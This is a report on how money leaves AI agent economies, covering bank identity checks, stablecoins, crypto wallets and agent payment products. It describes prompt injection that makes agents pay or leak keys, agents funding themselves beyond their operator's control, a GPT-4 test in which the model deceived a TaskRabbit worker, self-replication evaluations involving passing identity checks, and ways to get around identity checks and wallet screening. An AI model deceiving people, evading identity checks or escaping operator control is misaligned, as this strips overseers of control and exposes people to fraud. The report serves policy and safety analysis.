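# How money leaves AI agent economies: identity checks, stablecoins and agent payment protocols

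## Agent economies and the points where money leaves them

An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents can also pay for things such as a data feed, computing time or another agent's work. Nearly every agent has an operator, the person or company that runs it and is legally responsible for it.

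Money can leave an agent economy when an operator converts an agent's earnings into dollars to pay staff, or when the agent spends its earnings directly on a server or a human freelancer. An exit point is any place where value held inside the economy becomes money, goods, services or labour outside it.

Bank accounts are the most closely guarded of these exits. Banks must establish which person or company stands behind each account. Software is neither, so an agent cannot become a bank's customer in its own name. It can, however, control a crypto wallet, which is software that keeps the secret keys to digital tokens and which anyone can set up without showing a passport. Brian Armstrong, the founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said of agents that "they can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet". Kennedy, in *When AI agents start making payments*, reads this remark as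 a sign of strain in a payment system that assumes human customers. Legally, however, an agent cannot own assets, enter contracts or bear liability, according to the notes of a June 2026 meeting in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Even so, whoever holds the keys can move the tokens, regardless of who legally owns them.

### Agents that pay agents

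*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives an example in which robot A offers to pay robot B for the time and energy to do a physical job near B. B does not know whether the price is fair, so it pays C, an agent with no body that knows more about where the other robots are, for a summary of that information. B can then take the job or look for a better one. A and B can also trade C the information they collect through their own sensors. No human takes part in any of these deals. C builds up a balance from them, but its operator has to pay for electricity in ordinary money.

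AI agents already pay one another. In August 2024 Coinbase announced its first payment from one AI agent to another. PYMNTS reported that one agent used crypto to buy text from the other's language model. Companies have since published several standards for such payments. The most widely used is x402, which lets a web server quote a price to a program and take a crypto payment immediately.

The sums are still tiny, much smaller than the headline counts suggest. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 transactions since May 2025. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million, about half the total. An ordinary script on a timer leaves the same record as an agent, so Hodge could only estimate a range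 for the agents' share of the remaining money. A permissive test, which counted payers whose amounts varied and averaged under a dollar, gave 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million. A strict test, which also required months of sustained activity and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller, gave 0.6%, or roughly $150,000. Hodge acknowledges that both tests would miss an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price, and there may be many of those.

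*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead examined whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. It covered 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on a single blockchain over 280 days. About 21% were wallets paying themselves or money circling in closed loops, and a further 64% ran between linked wallets. Only $187,861 could be traced to a named service, and at most $20.3 million could be independent trade. Neither study covers purchases that agents make with an operator's card, so the agent economy is larger than these figures show by an unknown amount. But the part on public blockchains is still so small that weak checks at the points where money leaves can't yet have led to large losses.

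### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy a "sandbox" and describe it by two independent properties, its origin and its permeability. People may build a sandbox deliberately, for instance to run experiments safely, or it may arise by accident as firms deploy agents for their own reasons. Its permeability is how far events inside it can affect the human economy, and the reverse. They forecast that, unless something changes, the world will get a vast agent economy that is both accidental and permeable. They acknowledge that a fully permeable accidental sandbox is just agents taking part in the existing economy, and that the word "sandbox" is then useful only for pointing out that there were alternatives.

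The obvious alternative is to seal it. They reject this flatly: "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents have to deal with humans and traditional businesses, which use traditional currencies. If C could spend its fees only on more information from other robots, no operator would pay to run C. A sealed market may still be worth building as a laboratory, and the paper allows for that, but an economy that is to do anything for people needs some way in and out. What remains open is how wide the opening should be and who watches it. (One of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money.)

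Tomašev and colleagues argue that no single actor controls an agent economy's permeability, because it results from many human choices. If one marketplace forbids withdrawals, operators who want their earnings will move their agents to one that allows withdrawals. The first marketplace will lose those customers, and the agent economy as a whole will be about as open as before. Each operator gains from being able to withdraw money and bears only a small share of the harm if a crisis spreads through those withdrawals, so participants would have to solve a collective action problem to reduce permeability. This is why Tomašev and colleagues think the accidental, permeable outcome is the default.

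The same paper calls permeability "the critical and controllable design variable", which is in some tension with the claim that no one controls it. Both can be true only if some body can set rules that bind everyone at once. Governments have largely done this for banks. Customer identification follows an international standard, and a bank that waives it to win business is breaking the law. Bank identity checks are therefore at least one gate between agents and the human economy that a cautious firm does not have to maintain alone.

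Tomašev and colleagues allow that an agent economy could become partly impermeable by itself, because of practical difficulties in transactions between humans and AIs. They also list as an obstacle to agent markets that today's economic infrastructure serves only individual and corporate users, but they don't pursue the idea that this obstacle could also be the boundary. A follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls for deliberately separating agent markets from real-world financial systems and having a human verify financial transactions before they take effect outside. That person would decide whether a particular payment should go ahead, whereas a bank uses an identity check to establish who the customer is.

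### Earn, hold, move, convert or spend

Value leaves an agent economy in four steps: an agent earns it, holds it, moves it, and then converts or spends it. The firms involved differ from step to step, and some steps may involve no firm.

When a person or another agent pays an agent on a public blockchain, the payment is nearly always in a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Typically, a company issues the tokens in exchange for dollars, keeps reserves, and promises to redeem each token for a dollar on demand. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard against money laundering, reports that over 250 stablecoins were in circulation by mid-2025, with a total value above $300 billion (*Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets*, 2026). Agents use few of these, and Hodge found that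 99.6% of x402 value settled in just one, the dollar stablecoin USDC.

The agent needs a wallet to hold the tokens. A blockchain is a shared public ledger that records how many tokens sit at each address. Every address has a matching private key, a very long secret number, and whoever has the key can sign a transfer that the network will accept. *A402*, a 2026 proposal for a new agent payment system, describes this as "decoupling asset ownership from physical identity". In a self-held wallet, which regulators call "unhosted", only the user controls the keys. In a custodial wallet, a company keeps the keys for the user and can therefore refuse to sign a transfer. The difference matters for agents because a program can generate a key without anyone's permission. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable noted that software can create millions of wallets in seconds.

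The agent moves tokens by signing a transfer to another address. If both wallets are self-held, the transfer can go through without any firm that is required to check who is paying whom. FATF calls this a peer-to-peer transaction and counts it as a key vulnerability of stablecoins. The public ledger shows the transfer and the addresses involved, but not the names of their owners.

In the last step, the holder can convert the tokens through an off-ramp, a service such as an exchange that turns crypto into bank money. The holder can also spend the tokens directly with a merchant, hosting company or freelancer who accepts them, which involves no conversion, at least not by the agent.

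Identity checks happen mainly at the off-ramp and the bank. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require financial firms to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. The duty to establish and verify who a customer is is called know your customer (KYC). FATF's standard extends these duties to businesses that exchange, transfer or keep crypto for others, which regulators call virtual asset service providers (VASPs). A person who keeps their own keys and trades on their own behalf is not a VASP, and presumably neither is a program that does the same.

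### What an open exit lets out, and who needs it open

Tomašev and colleagues worry first about crashes. Their precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe market collapse that most accounts attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could intervene. In a sufficiently permeable agent economy, a crash among agents could spread to the savings and businesses of people who had never used one. Identity checks offer little protection, because an agent whose operator has given a bank every document it asked for can join a sell-off just as quickly as an anonymous agent.

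KYC is better suited to dealing with fraud. Behaviour that is only a curiosity inside a sealed market, such as one agent learning to exploit another's weaknesses, becomes theft once the proceeds can leave. The roundtable participants were particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to make an agent that reads them send a payment. One injected instruction can exploit the same flaw in thousands of copies of an agent at once, whereas a phishing email has to fool people individually. Still, a thief who wants dollars has to collect them somewhere, and a named account there gives investigators somebody to look for.

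The hardest case is an agent that funds itself. An operator can ordinarily stop an agent by no longer paying for the computers it runs on, but an agent that earns its own tokens and pays its own hosting bill can keep running without the operator's money. It doesn't need a bank account if one hosting company accepts its stablecoins. Some people want agents to have this independence. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a digital identity for agents "capable of acting independently of any human sponsor", and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) treats earning revenue and paying for outside resources as conditions of an agent's true independence. The roundtable participants said that experiments with fully autonomous agent-to-agent economies were already under way at the margins of the blockchain world, and that the law did not provide for them.

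Closing the points where money leaves agent economies would stop much of this, but it would also stop honest trade. Agents buy most of their data and computing from companies that have salaries to pay and won't accept tokens they can never turn into money. The existing payment system could not easily take over. Standard online card processing in the United States costs 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a data request priced at a tenth of a cent would be about 300 times the price. Sellers have mostly dealt with this by charging a monthly subscription, which doesn't suit an agent that needs a single answer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes an agent that monitors financial risk and sees that some collateral has become volatile. The agent may need one outside service immediately and can't wait for a procurement department, but its employer would be foolish to give it an unrestricted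 company card or private key.

A company can let its agent draw on company funds within set limits, so the agent doesn't need money of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls the assumption that it does the first mistake in thinking about agents as corporate spenders. Drawing on company funds mostly solves the identity problem, since the bank already knows the company. It is unclear how many agents will work this way, but it seems the likelier arrangement for large firms. The identity problem remains for agents that accumulate value in wallets, whether for an operator who would rather not give a name or for no operator at all.

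The bank's identity check could act as a boundary for those agents, although nobody designed it as one. Its purpose is to keep criminals' money out of finance, and it shuts out software only because software is neither a person nor a company. It could still contain agents if value has to pass through a bank, or a firm with similar duties, before it can do much in the human economy, and if the person or company named on the account is actually responsible for the agent. The second condition is in doubt when an operator opens an account and lets an agent run it. Spending stablecoins directly, without cashing out, undermines the first. FATF already has cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods this way, and it has urged governments to watch whether people start making ordinary purchases this way too. It also acknowledges that data on how much people buy with stablecoins, or send between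 self-held wallets, remain limited.

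## How identity checks at banks stop an agent, and how they are passed

US banks check identity under the federal customer identification rule. Its full text is in *Customer identification program requirements for banks* on the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule requires each bank to have written procedures that let it "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", which is a lower standard than certainty. Each bank designs its procedures around its own risks, such as the kinds of account it offers and the ways people can open them, so two banks can treat the same applicant differently and both obey the rule.

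### Opening an account

The bank must collect an individual's name, date of birth, street address and identification number before opening an account. A US person must give a taxpayer number. Anyone else can give the number of a passport, or of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. A company, partnership or trust must give its name, a physical location such as its main office, and its own identification number.

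The bank must then verify these details, but can do so within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can check documents, typically a passport or driver's licence for an individual and certified articles of incorporation for a company. It can also use other methods, such as comparing the details with a credit bureau's records or asking other banks for references. Nobody at the bank has to meet the customer, and the rule expressly covers people who open accounts without appearing in person. In October 2026 federal regulators clarified that banks can also use government-issued digital credentials, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Clears Path for Digital IDs in Bank Customer Verification, With Caveats* (2026).

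A bank that can't verify someone's identity needs procedures for refusing or closing the account and for deciding when to report the matter to the authorities. It also has to set terms for using the account while checks continue, so some applicants get limited use of an account before the bank has confirmed who they are.

When the customer is a company, the bank also has to find out who its beneficial owners are, meaning the individuals who ultimately own or control it. A neighbouring section of the eCFR includes them in the customer information that a bank must maintain and update. In practice, firms set an ownership threshold. Meow, a financial technology company that opens business accounts at partner banks, verifies anyone who owns at least 25% of a US company or 10% of a foreign one, according to its *Understanding Beneficial Ownership*. This leaves a gap, since a US company with five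 equal owners has nobody at 25%. The definition of a beneficial owner used for reports to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, also covers any individual who exercises substantial control over a company.

German law requires companies to enter their beneficial owners in a national Transparency Register. If no one qualifies, the company registers a managing director or other legal representative, whom the law treats as the owner. Stripe's *Beneficial owners according to the Money Laundering Act* calls this person a "fictitious beneficial owner". A German company run entirely by an agent would therefore still have a human's name in the register, though that person might have little to do with its decisions.

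US banks pay less attention to the people who operate a company's account. The identification rule requires a bank to look into individuals "with authority or control over such account, including signatories" only when its risk assessment calls for it and it can't verify the company in the ordinary ways. If a company's papers are in order, the rule doesn't require the bank to ask who will send the payments, or whether an AI agent will.

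The bank must also check the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists within a reasonable time of opening the account. Separate sanctions lists cover many other people and organisations, and a match usually stops the application. Banks screen the names that the applicant supplies, so an agent acting for a sanctioned person can pass if the account is in somebody else's name.

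Once the account is open, the bank has to monitor it for suspicious transactions and keep its information about the customer up to date. It must also keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. Monitoring is the only step that concerns how the account is used, so this is where a bank would have to notice an agent's behaviour. Banks may not be good at this yet. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two speakers at an industry conference in June 2026 said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Forty small payments at three in the morning would look like theft if the customer normally made payments in person, but could be normal for a customer who uses an agent.

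### No documents and no legal personality

An agent fails as soon as the bank asks for its details, because it has no date of birth, home address or taxpayer number. Anchorage Digital, a crypto bank that sells accounts for agents to use, adds in *Who Banks the Agents?* that an agent has no phone to receive one-time passcodes.

These are practical obstacles that could be removed. A government or an industry body could issue numbers and credentials to agents, and several schemes already do something similar. Under the identification rule, regulators can also exempt any bank or type of account from the requirement, with the Treasury Secretary's agreement, if the exemption is consistent with sound banking and the purposes of the law against money laundering.

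The legal obstacle would remain, because the rule provides only for an individual or "a person other than an individual (such as a corporation, partnership, or trust)". An account is also a contract, under which the customer can owe the bank money and the bank can sue the customer. Kennedy notes that agents can't provide identity documents and can't sign contracts or accept liability, but doesn't separate these two problems, although a better credential solves only the first.

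A newly arrived immigrant who has lost all her papers is a legal person who can't easily prove who she is. The rule requires banks to have procedures for people who can't present photo identification, and it lets banks open an account for someone still waiting for a taxpayer number. An agent with flawless forged papers isn't a legal person, but it can satisfy every request for documents. The bank's contract is then with somebody who doesn't exist, or who doesn't know that the account exists.

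An agent can lawfully get around part of this by working through a company. The law treats a company as a person, so the company can be the bank's customer while an agent handles all of its daily business. The bank will still want to know which humans own the company, and an agent can't be one of them.

### Testing Armstrong's claim

Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong wrote on X on 9 March 2026 that agents can't open a bank account, because of KYC requirements, but can own a crypto wallet. He predicted that very soon more agents than humans would be making transactions, and that the agents would use crypto. He had a commercial interest in this, since Coinbase had launched its Agentic Wallets product less than a month earlier, as FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* points out.

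He is right that an agent can't open a bank account in its own name, but he applies different tests to banks and wallets. He asks whether an agent can be the legal holder of a bank account, but only whether it can hold the keys to a wallet, although he uses the word "own". An agent can't legally own tokens any more than it can own a bank balance, but it can control either in practice. Agents were operating business bank accounts within weeks of his post.

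An agent can still get a wallet without any human involvement, whereas a bank account needs at least one person who passes the identity check or appears to. This requirement is a small inconvenience for an operator who is willing to give a name.

Much of the agents' preference for crypto may also come from card fees rather than identity checks. Anchorage Digital cites an analysis by the crypto firm Keyrock of about 176 million agent payments on blockchains over a year. Roughly three-quarters of them were smaller than the 30-cent fixed part of a card fee, so even an agent with a bank account would still have a reason to make those payments in stablecoins.

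### Agents that spend from a person's account

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, grades agents by how much they decide. At level 0, the agent only gives advice. At level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At level 2, it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review from time to time. At level 3, people set only high-level goals and constraints. The bank's identity check is the same at every level because the bank identifies the account holder, who doesn't change.

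Some consumer products remain at the bottom of this scale. OnePay, a US financial app, lets customers connect an account to Claude, ChatGPT or another AI tool. According to OnePay, once the customer authorises the connection, the agent can retrieve data to answer questions about spending or credit history.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, work across the apps and accounts that their users connect. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI gave them a way to pay by card. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how it works. The user adds a Visa, Mastercard or American Express card once. The Dot helps to choose a purchase, and the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The system charges the card through a payment token, a substitute for the card number, so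 the agent never has the real card details. The money comes from an ordinary card account, not crypto, and the card's issuer has already identified the cardholder.

In this version, a person decides on every payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. OpenAI says users will eventually be able to delegate purchases entirely by setting spending limits, categories or time periods and approving in advance. The fingerprint would then show that the right person set the limits, perhaps weeks earlier, but not that they wanted a particular purchase or knew about it.

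The launch covered only US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. Dots themselves have spread faster. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that they were available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan.

Sellers can refuse an agent even when the bank has no objection, so a verified card is not always enough for an agent to spend money. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's shopping agent, Muse, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in the week that ChatGPT Wallet launched. Each seller makes this decision for commercial reasons and can reverse it whenever agents start to look like good customers.

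### "Agentic banking" and who gets verified

Companies that sell business accounts for agents to run make the boldest claims. Meow announced what it called the first agentic banking platform on 8 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*. In the company's launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, Crawford (2026) listed what an agent could do from start to finish: apply for an account, "complete KYC", get approved, issue cards, pay contractors and send wires. Read literally, this would refute Armstrong's post, published within the previous month.

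The venture capital firm Archetype tried the service that April with a single typed instruction. Its *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the agent read Meow's documentation and worked through the application by itself, but a human still had to sign off on the verification documents. By July Meow was presenting this human step as a deliberate choice. In *Founder Identity Verification*, Crawford (2026) called the identity step "the single human-touch moment" when an agent forms a company and opens its account.

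In Crawford's account, the agent asks Plaid, an outside company that performs identity checks, to start a verification, then passes the resulting link to the founder, who has to complete it. The founder photographs a government ID and takes a selfie, which Plaid compares with the photograph on the ID. The founder also gives a tax number and a home address, which Plaid checks against official or postal records. Plaid sends the result to the partner bank, which does its own compliance checks. The agent receives only a reference number, a pass or fail, and a timestamp. A match with the US sanctions list blocks the application immediately, and the founder has to take that up with the bank's compliance staff.

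Meow and its bank verify the company's human owners. Meow may also ask for formation papers, a tax number letter, proof of the business address and the owners' IDs, and can ask for more if the company's industry, country or ownership structure looks risky. None of this describes the agent. Meow is not a bank, and the accounts are at Grasshopper Bank, which has the legal duty to know the customer.

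Meow's developer interface also accepts identity details from whoever already holds them, and those who don't have the details can use the verification link instead, according to Meow's *Submit representative KYC data*. This option is presumably for firms that have already collected their clients' documents. It qualifies the idea of a single human step, because the person concerned may not be present when the data is submitted, although verification still follows.

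The other qualification, which seems more important, is that a founder only has to pass the check once. Meow reuses the verified profile for later companies, and its agent doesn't ask for another ID or selfie. A second provider, Naive, advertises the same feature as "Verify a founder once, form ten companies" and recommends it for fleets of single-purpose companies. One person can therefore become the named human behind many businesses that agents run. The bank can still hold that person responsible, but they may know very little about most of the businesses.

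Naive also suggests that customers give its verification file to other banks to skip a duplicate check. Under the identification rule, however, a bank may rely on another institution's check only if the reliance is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises that institution, and the institution certifies its anti-money-laundering programme every year under a contract. If these conditions are not met, a bank that accepts the file as evidence is still responsible for the check.

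### Who decides, and who answers for it

Owners of Meow accounts can limit what the agent does after the account is open. By default, a person must approve each payment the agent requests, for instance by text message. Owners can also switch wires, bank transfers and card spending on or off and set caps per payment or per day. Crawford promised at the launch that no money moves without approval, but left it unclear whether an owner can approve a whole category in advance, which would let a card purchase under the cap go through without review. Advance approval could be the difference between level 1 and level 2 in Mao and colleagues' terms.

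Anchorage Digital argues that an attacker can use prompt injection to remove a limit enforced by the agent itself, whereas the agent can't exceed a limit the bank enforces on the account, whatever the agent has read. Anchorage sells such accounts, but the argument is sound. Its co-founder Nathan McCauley compares this to giving the agent an allowance. An allowance caps the loss, but a fraudulent payment below the cap will still go through.

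A bank can decline a payment, freeze an account or close it, and it is fairly settled in law that the bank's customer for these purposes is the agent's operator. The identity check doesn't establish who chose a particular payment. Suppose a consultant passes the check in January and then lets an agent choose and pay subcontractors. In June the bank's records will show that the consultant paid a stranger in another country, but not whether she chose the stranger, approved the agent's choice without reading it, or never knew about it.

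Banks have been able to accept agents without changing the identification rule because companies have always let employees make payments, even though the bank identified only the owner. But an investigator can question a bookkeeper and a court can punish one, and that prospect keeps many bookkeepers honest. With an agent, only the operator can be deterred, so a great deal depends on whether operators are actually held responsible for what their agents get wrong.

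Under AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in their defence that it acted autonomously. This stops an operator from blaming the agent as though it were an independent third party. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, so Anchorage Digital goes too far in concluding that all of these parties are now "on the hook".

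It is still unsettled whether banks or their customers are liable for what the customers' AI agents do. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026) reported that regulators were examining how banks' policies assign this liability and whether some of those policies are unfair. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Wallet leaves existing card protections in place for "eligible disputes". It is far from clear that a purchase is eligible if the customer's own agent made it within the customer's limits but chose badly.

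*‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of the financial technology company Ant Digital Technologies, on what a bank would need to know about an agent: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" An ordinary bank check answers the second question fairly well if the account holder is also the operator. Agent credentials are an attempt to answer the other two. The article also quotes Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, who said that he had never seen an agent's technology itself lead to a bad outcome, and that the trouble had always been in the processes, compliance and controls around it.

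### Hired, deceived and forged people

All of this assumes that the operator is willing to be identified. An operator who wants to stay hidden, or an agent with no operator, needs another person's identity or an invented one.

Criminals have long paid people, known as money mules, to move funds through their own accounts, and nominee directors lend their names to companies they don't run. An agent with some stablecoins could in principle pay for the same services. The hired person passes the check with a genuine passport, a matching selfie and a name that is on no list. The bank correctly identifies its customer but doesn't learn who controls the money. Its best remaining chance of detecting the arrangement is to notice later that the payments don't fit the customer's life. Investigators can question the hired person, and that risk presumably deters some people and raises the price others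 charge.

A person can also help an agent without knowing that it is one. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test of whether the model could get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This shows only that a model could deceive a worker into doing a small task. Lending one's identity for a bank account is a much bigger favour, with legal risks that most people would recognise. A job advertisement from a plausible company might be a more effective way to obtain an identity, since people routinely give employers their identity documents.

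Forgery removes the need for a human accomplice. Providers defend against it by checking that several pieces of evidence agree. In Meow's process, Plaid compares the ID with the template of the authority that supposedly issued it, the selfie with the ID, and the tax number with official records, so a convincing picture of a driver's licence is not enough. Plaid also looks for signs of a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details. Crawford's claim that the selfie step "prevents" the use of stolen IDs is optimistic. In November 2024, after an increase in reports from banks, FinCEN warned them that criminals were using AI-generated images and video to get past identity checks.

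These were human criminals using AI as a tool. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether an AI agent could pass such a check by itself. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing KYC checks to reach financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In the first results, from April 2025, models struggled with KYC checks, although they could already do many of the other tasks.

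Models have improved quickly since then. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at the early stages of self-replication, obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

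The 60% covers all 11 evaluations together, so it is not a pass rate for identity checks. The institute also cautions that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But the models it tested are now well over a year old, and current ones are much more capable, so they may no longer struggle with KYC checks.

A model that reliably passed the identity check would still have to keep the account. A bank can ask for new documents months later or freeze the balance because a payment looks suspicious, and the customer may have to satisfy compliance staff before getting the money back. An agent using an invented customer would have to keep satisfying the bank for as long as it needed the account, which is harder than getting a single application approved.

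## What an agent can do with a crypto wallet and no bank account

An agent that can't open a bank account can still make itself a crypto wallet, because a wallet starts as a random number. The agent's software picks this number, called the private key, which is typically 256 binary digits long. A standard calculation turns the key into a public key and then into a shorter address that other people can send tokens to. The calculation is practically impossible to reverse, so the agent can publish its address without giving away the private key. This takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, even one with no internet connection. There are about 10^77 possible private keys, so in practice two programs will never pick the same one, and nobody has to keep a register of the keys in use.

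An agent can create a crypto wallet without submitting an application that someone could reject. It can also create many of them. After North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025, they moved the money through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets, according to FATF.

A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to send the agent its first tokens. Most blockchains also charge a small fee in their own token for each transfer, and an agent that has only USDC may need some of that token to pay it. Coinbase covers these fees for agents that use its wallets.

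### How a payment goes through

To make a payment, the agent writes a short message containing the token, the recipient and the amount. It adds a serial number, so that nobody can submit the same payment twice, and uses the private key to compute a signature for the message. It then sends both to the computers that run the blockchain. They check that the signature matches the sender's address, that the address holds enough tokens, and that the serial number is the next in sequence. If all three checks pass, they add the transfer to the ledger. With USDC, the message is an instruction to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, which lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's.

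Payments from a crypto wallet can settle very quickly. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* reports that USDC payments settle in roughly 200 milliseconds through a service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers for agents.

The network never checks who is paying or why. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies can be combined, that owning a bitcoin simply means being the recipient in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. The network therefore can't distinguish an owner from a thief who has copied the key. If an agent and its operator both have the key, the ledger alone can't show which of them made a payment.

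The network has no way to reverse a payment, although the recipient can return the money. Coinbase tells users of its agent wallet that refunds depend on the seller.

### Who holds the key and who can refuse to sign

The key to a self-held wallet is usually stored on the machine where the agent runs, or somewhere else the agent can reach. No company has checked anyone's identity, and none can decline a transfer. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing the key can take everything in the wallet.

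A custodial wallet is much closer to a bank account. In June 2026 Coinbase began letting exchange customers connect an AI agent to their accounts to trade and pay on their behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). In November it gave them more control over how their agents trade, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The exchange holds the keys, knows who the customer is, and can refuse a transfer the agent requests.

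Coinbase makes the same distinction for software developers. A company that wants Coinbase to hold or move real funds for it must first supply documents such as incorporation certificates, proof of address and information about its beneficial owners. Developers whose users hold their own funds can start immediately, with "no business verification". Their servers can then create and manage wallets.

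Agentic Wallets, which Coinbase launched on 11 February 2026, fall between the two. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) explains that Coinbase keeps each private key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that protects its contents even from the machine's operator. The agent requests payments without ever seeing the key, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing the key. Users can cap the size of each payment and the total for a session. Coinbase also screens every transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks prohibited ones before they reach the blockchain.

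Even so, Reppel and Nickerson call the wallets non-custodial and promise "true self-custody". Coinbase reasons that the user controls the wallet by logging in with an email address and a one-time code. This is a loose use of the term, because FATF defines an unhosted wallet as one where the user has exclusive control over the keys, and a user whose transfer Coinbase has just blocked doesn't have that in any ordinary sense. But Coinbase also says users can export their keys from the non-custodial wallets on its developer platform. A user who does this can sign the same transfer with other software, where Coinbase's screening doesn't apply.

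| Wallet | Who holds the key | Whom the provider identifies | Who can refuse a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-held | The agent or its operator | Nobody | Only whoever holds the key |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | Coinbase's sealed hardware, for whoever controls the email account | The holder of an email address | Coinbase's screening, and limits set by the user |
| Exchange account with an agent connected | Coinbase | The account holder, under KYC rules | Coinbase and the account holder |

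(The company that issues a stablecoin can also freeze its tokens in any of these wallets.)

An email address is weak identification, since many providers issue them without asking for documents. The sanctions screening doesn't make up for this, because it can flag an address that the US government has listed but can't show that a sanctioned person is behind a new email account.

An agent with its own mailbox can also set up the wallet without any human involvement, just as it could with a self-held one. Coinbase publishes instructions for agents that need to use the wallet, and its *authenticate-wallet* tells an agent with access to email that "you can authenticate the wallet yourself". An agent without that access should ask its human for an email address and the code.

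Circle, which issues USDC and offers a rival agent wallet, gives the opposite advice. It warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the inbox can log in, perform any operation and change the spending policies. It tells users to enter the login code themselves. Coinbase's spending limits probably have the same weakness. In one version of its wallet, only the user can set limits or transfer funds through the wallet's own interface. This protects the user from an agent that can't log in to that interface, but the login also goes through email.

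Most of these products are still designed to keep a human in charge. Another Coinbase service, which connects an AI assistant to a person's existing wallet, requires the user to approve every payment. The AWS service has developers connect a Coinbase or Stripe wallet, fund it and set a spending limit for each session. These measures give operators reasonable control if they use them. But an operator who doesn't want such limits, or an agent that is no longer under its operator's control, can use a self-held wallet instead, and the blockchain will process the payments in the same way.

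### Spending tokens without converting them

An agent that can't find an exchange willing to take it as a customer may not need to cash out, because some sellers accept stablecoins. Reppel and Nickerson expect agents to pay for their own computing, data and storage, "creating truly self-sustaining machine economies".

Data is the easiest of these to buy today, because delivery is instant and the sums are small. The first version of the AWS service handles payments, often of a fraction of a cent, for data feeds and paywalled articles. Warner Bros. Discovery has tested selling premium content to agents through it. AWS planned to extend it to hotel bookings and other travel during 2026, according to PYMNTS.

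Agents can also buy some everyday goods. Coinbase's documentation for its assistant service covers Bitrefill, a shop that sells gift cards, phone credit and mobile data plans for USDC. The assistant signs in with a wallet signature, places an order, pays, and receives a redemption code in the chat. None of the steps Coinbase lists involves an identity document, though Bitrefill may add its own checks.

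An agent can use crypto to buy gift cards, then spend them at shops that don't handle crypto or even know it was involved. This lets it buy from many more shops than accept stablecoins. A gift card is a poor substitute for dollars because it usually works at only one retailer, but that may not matter if the agent needs one particular item.

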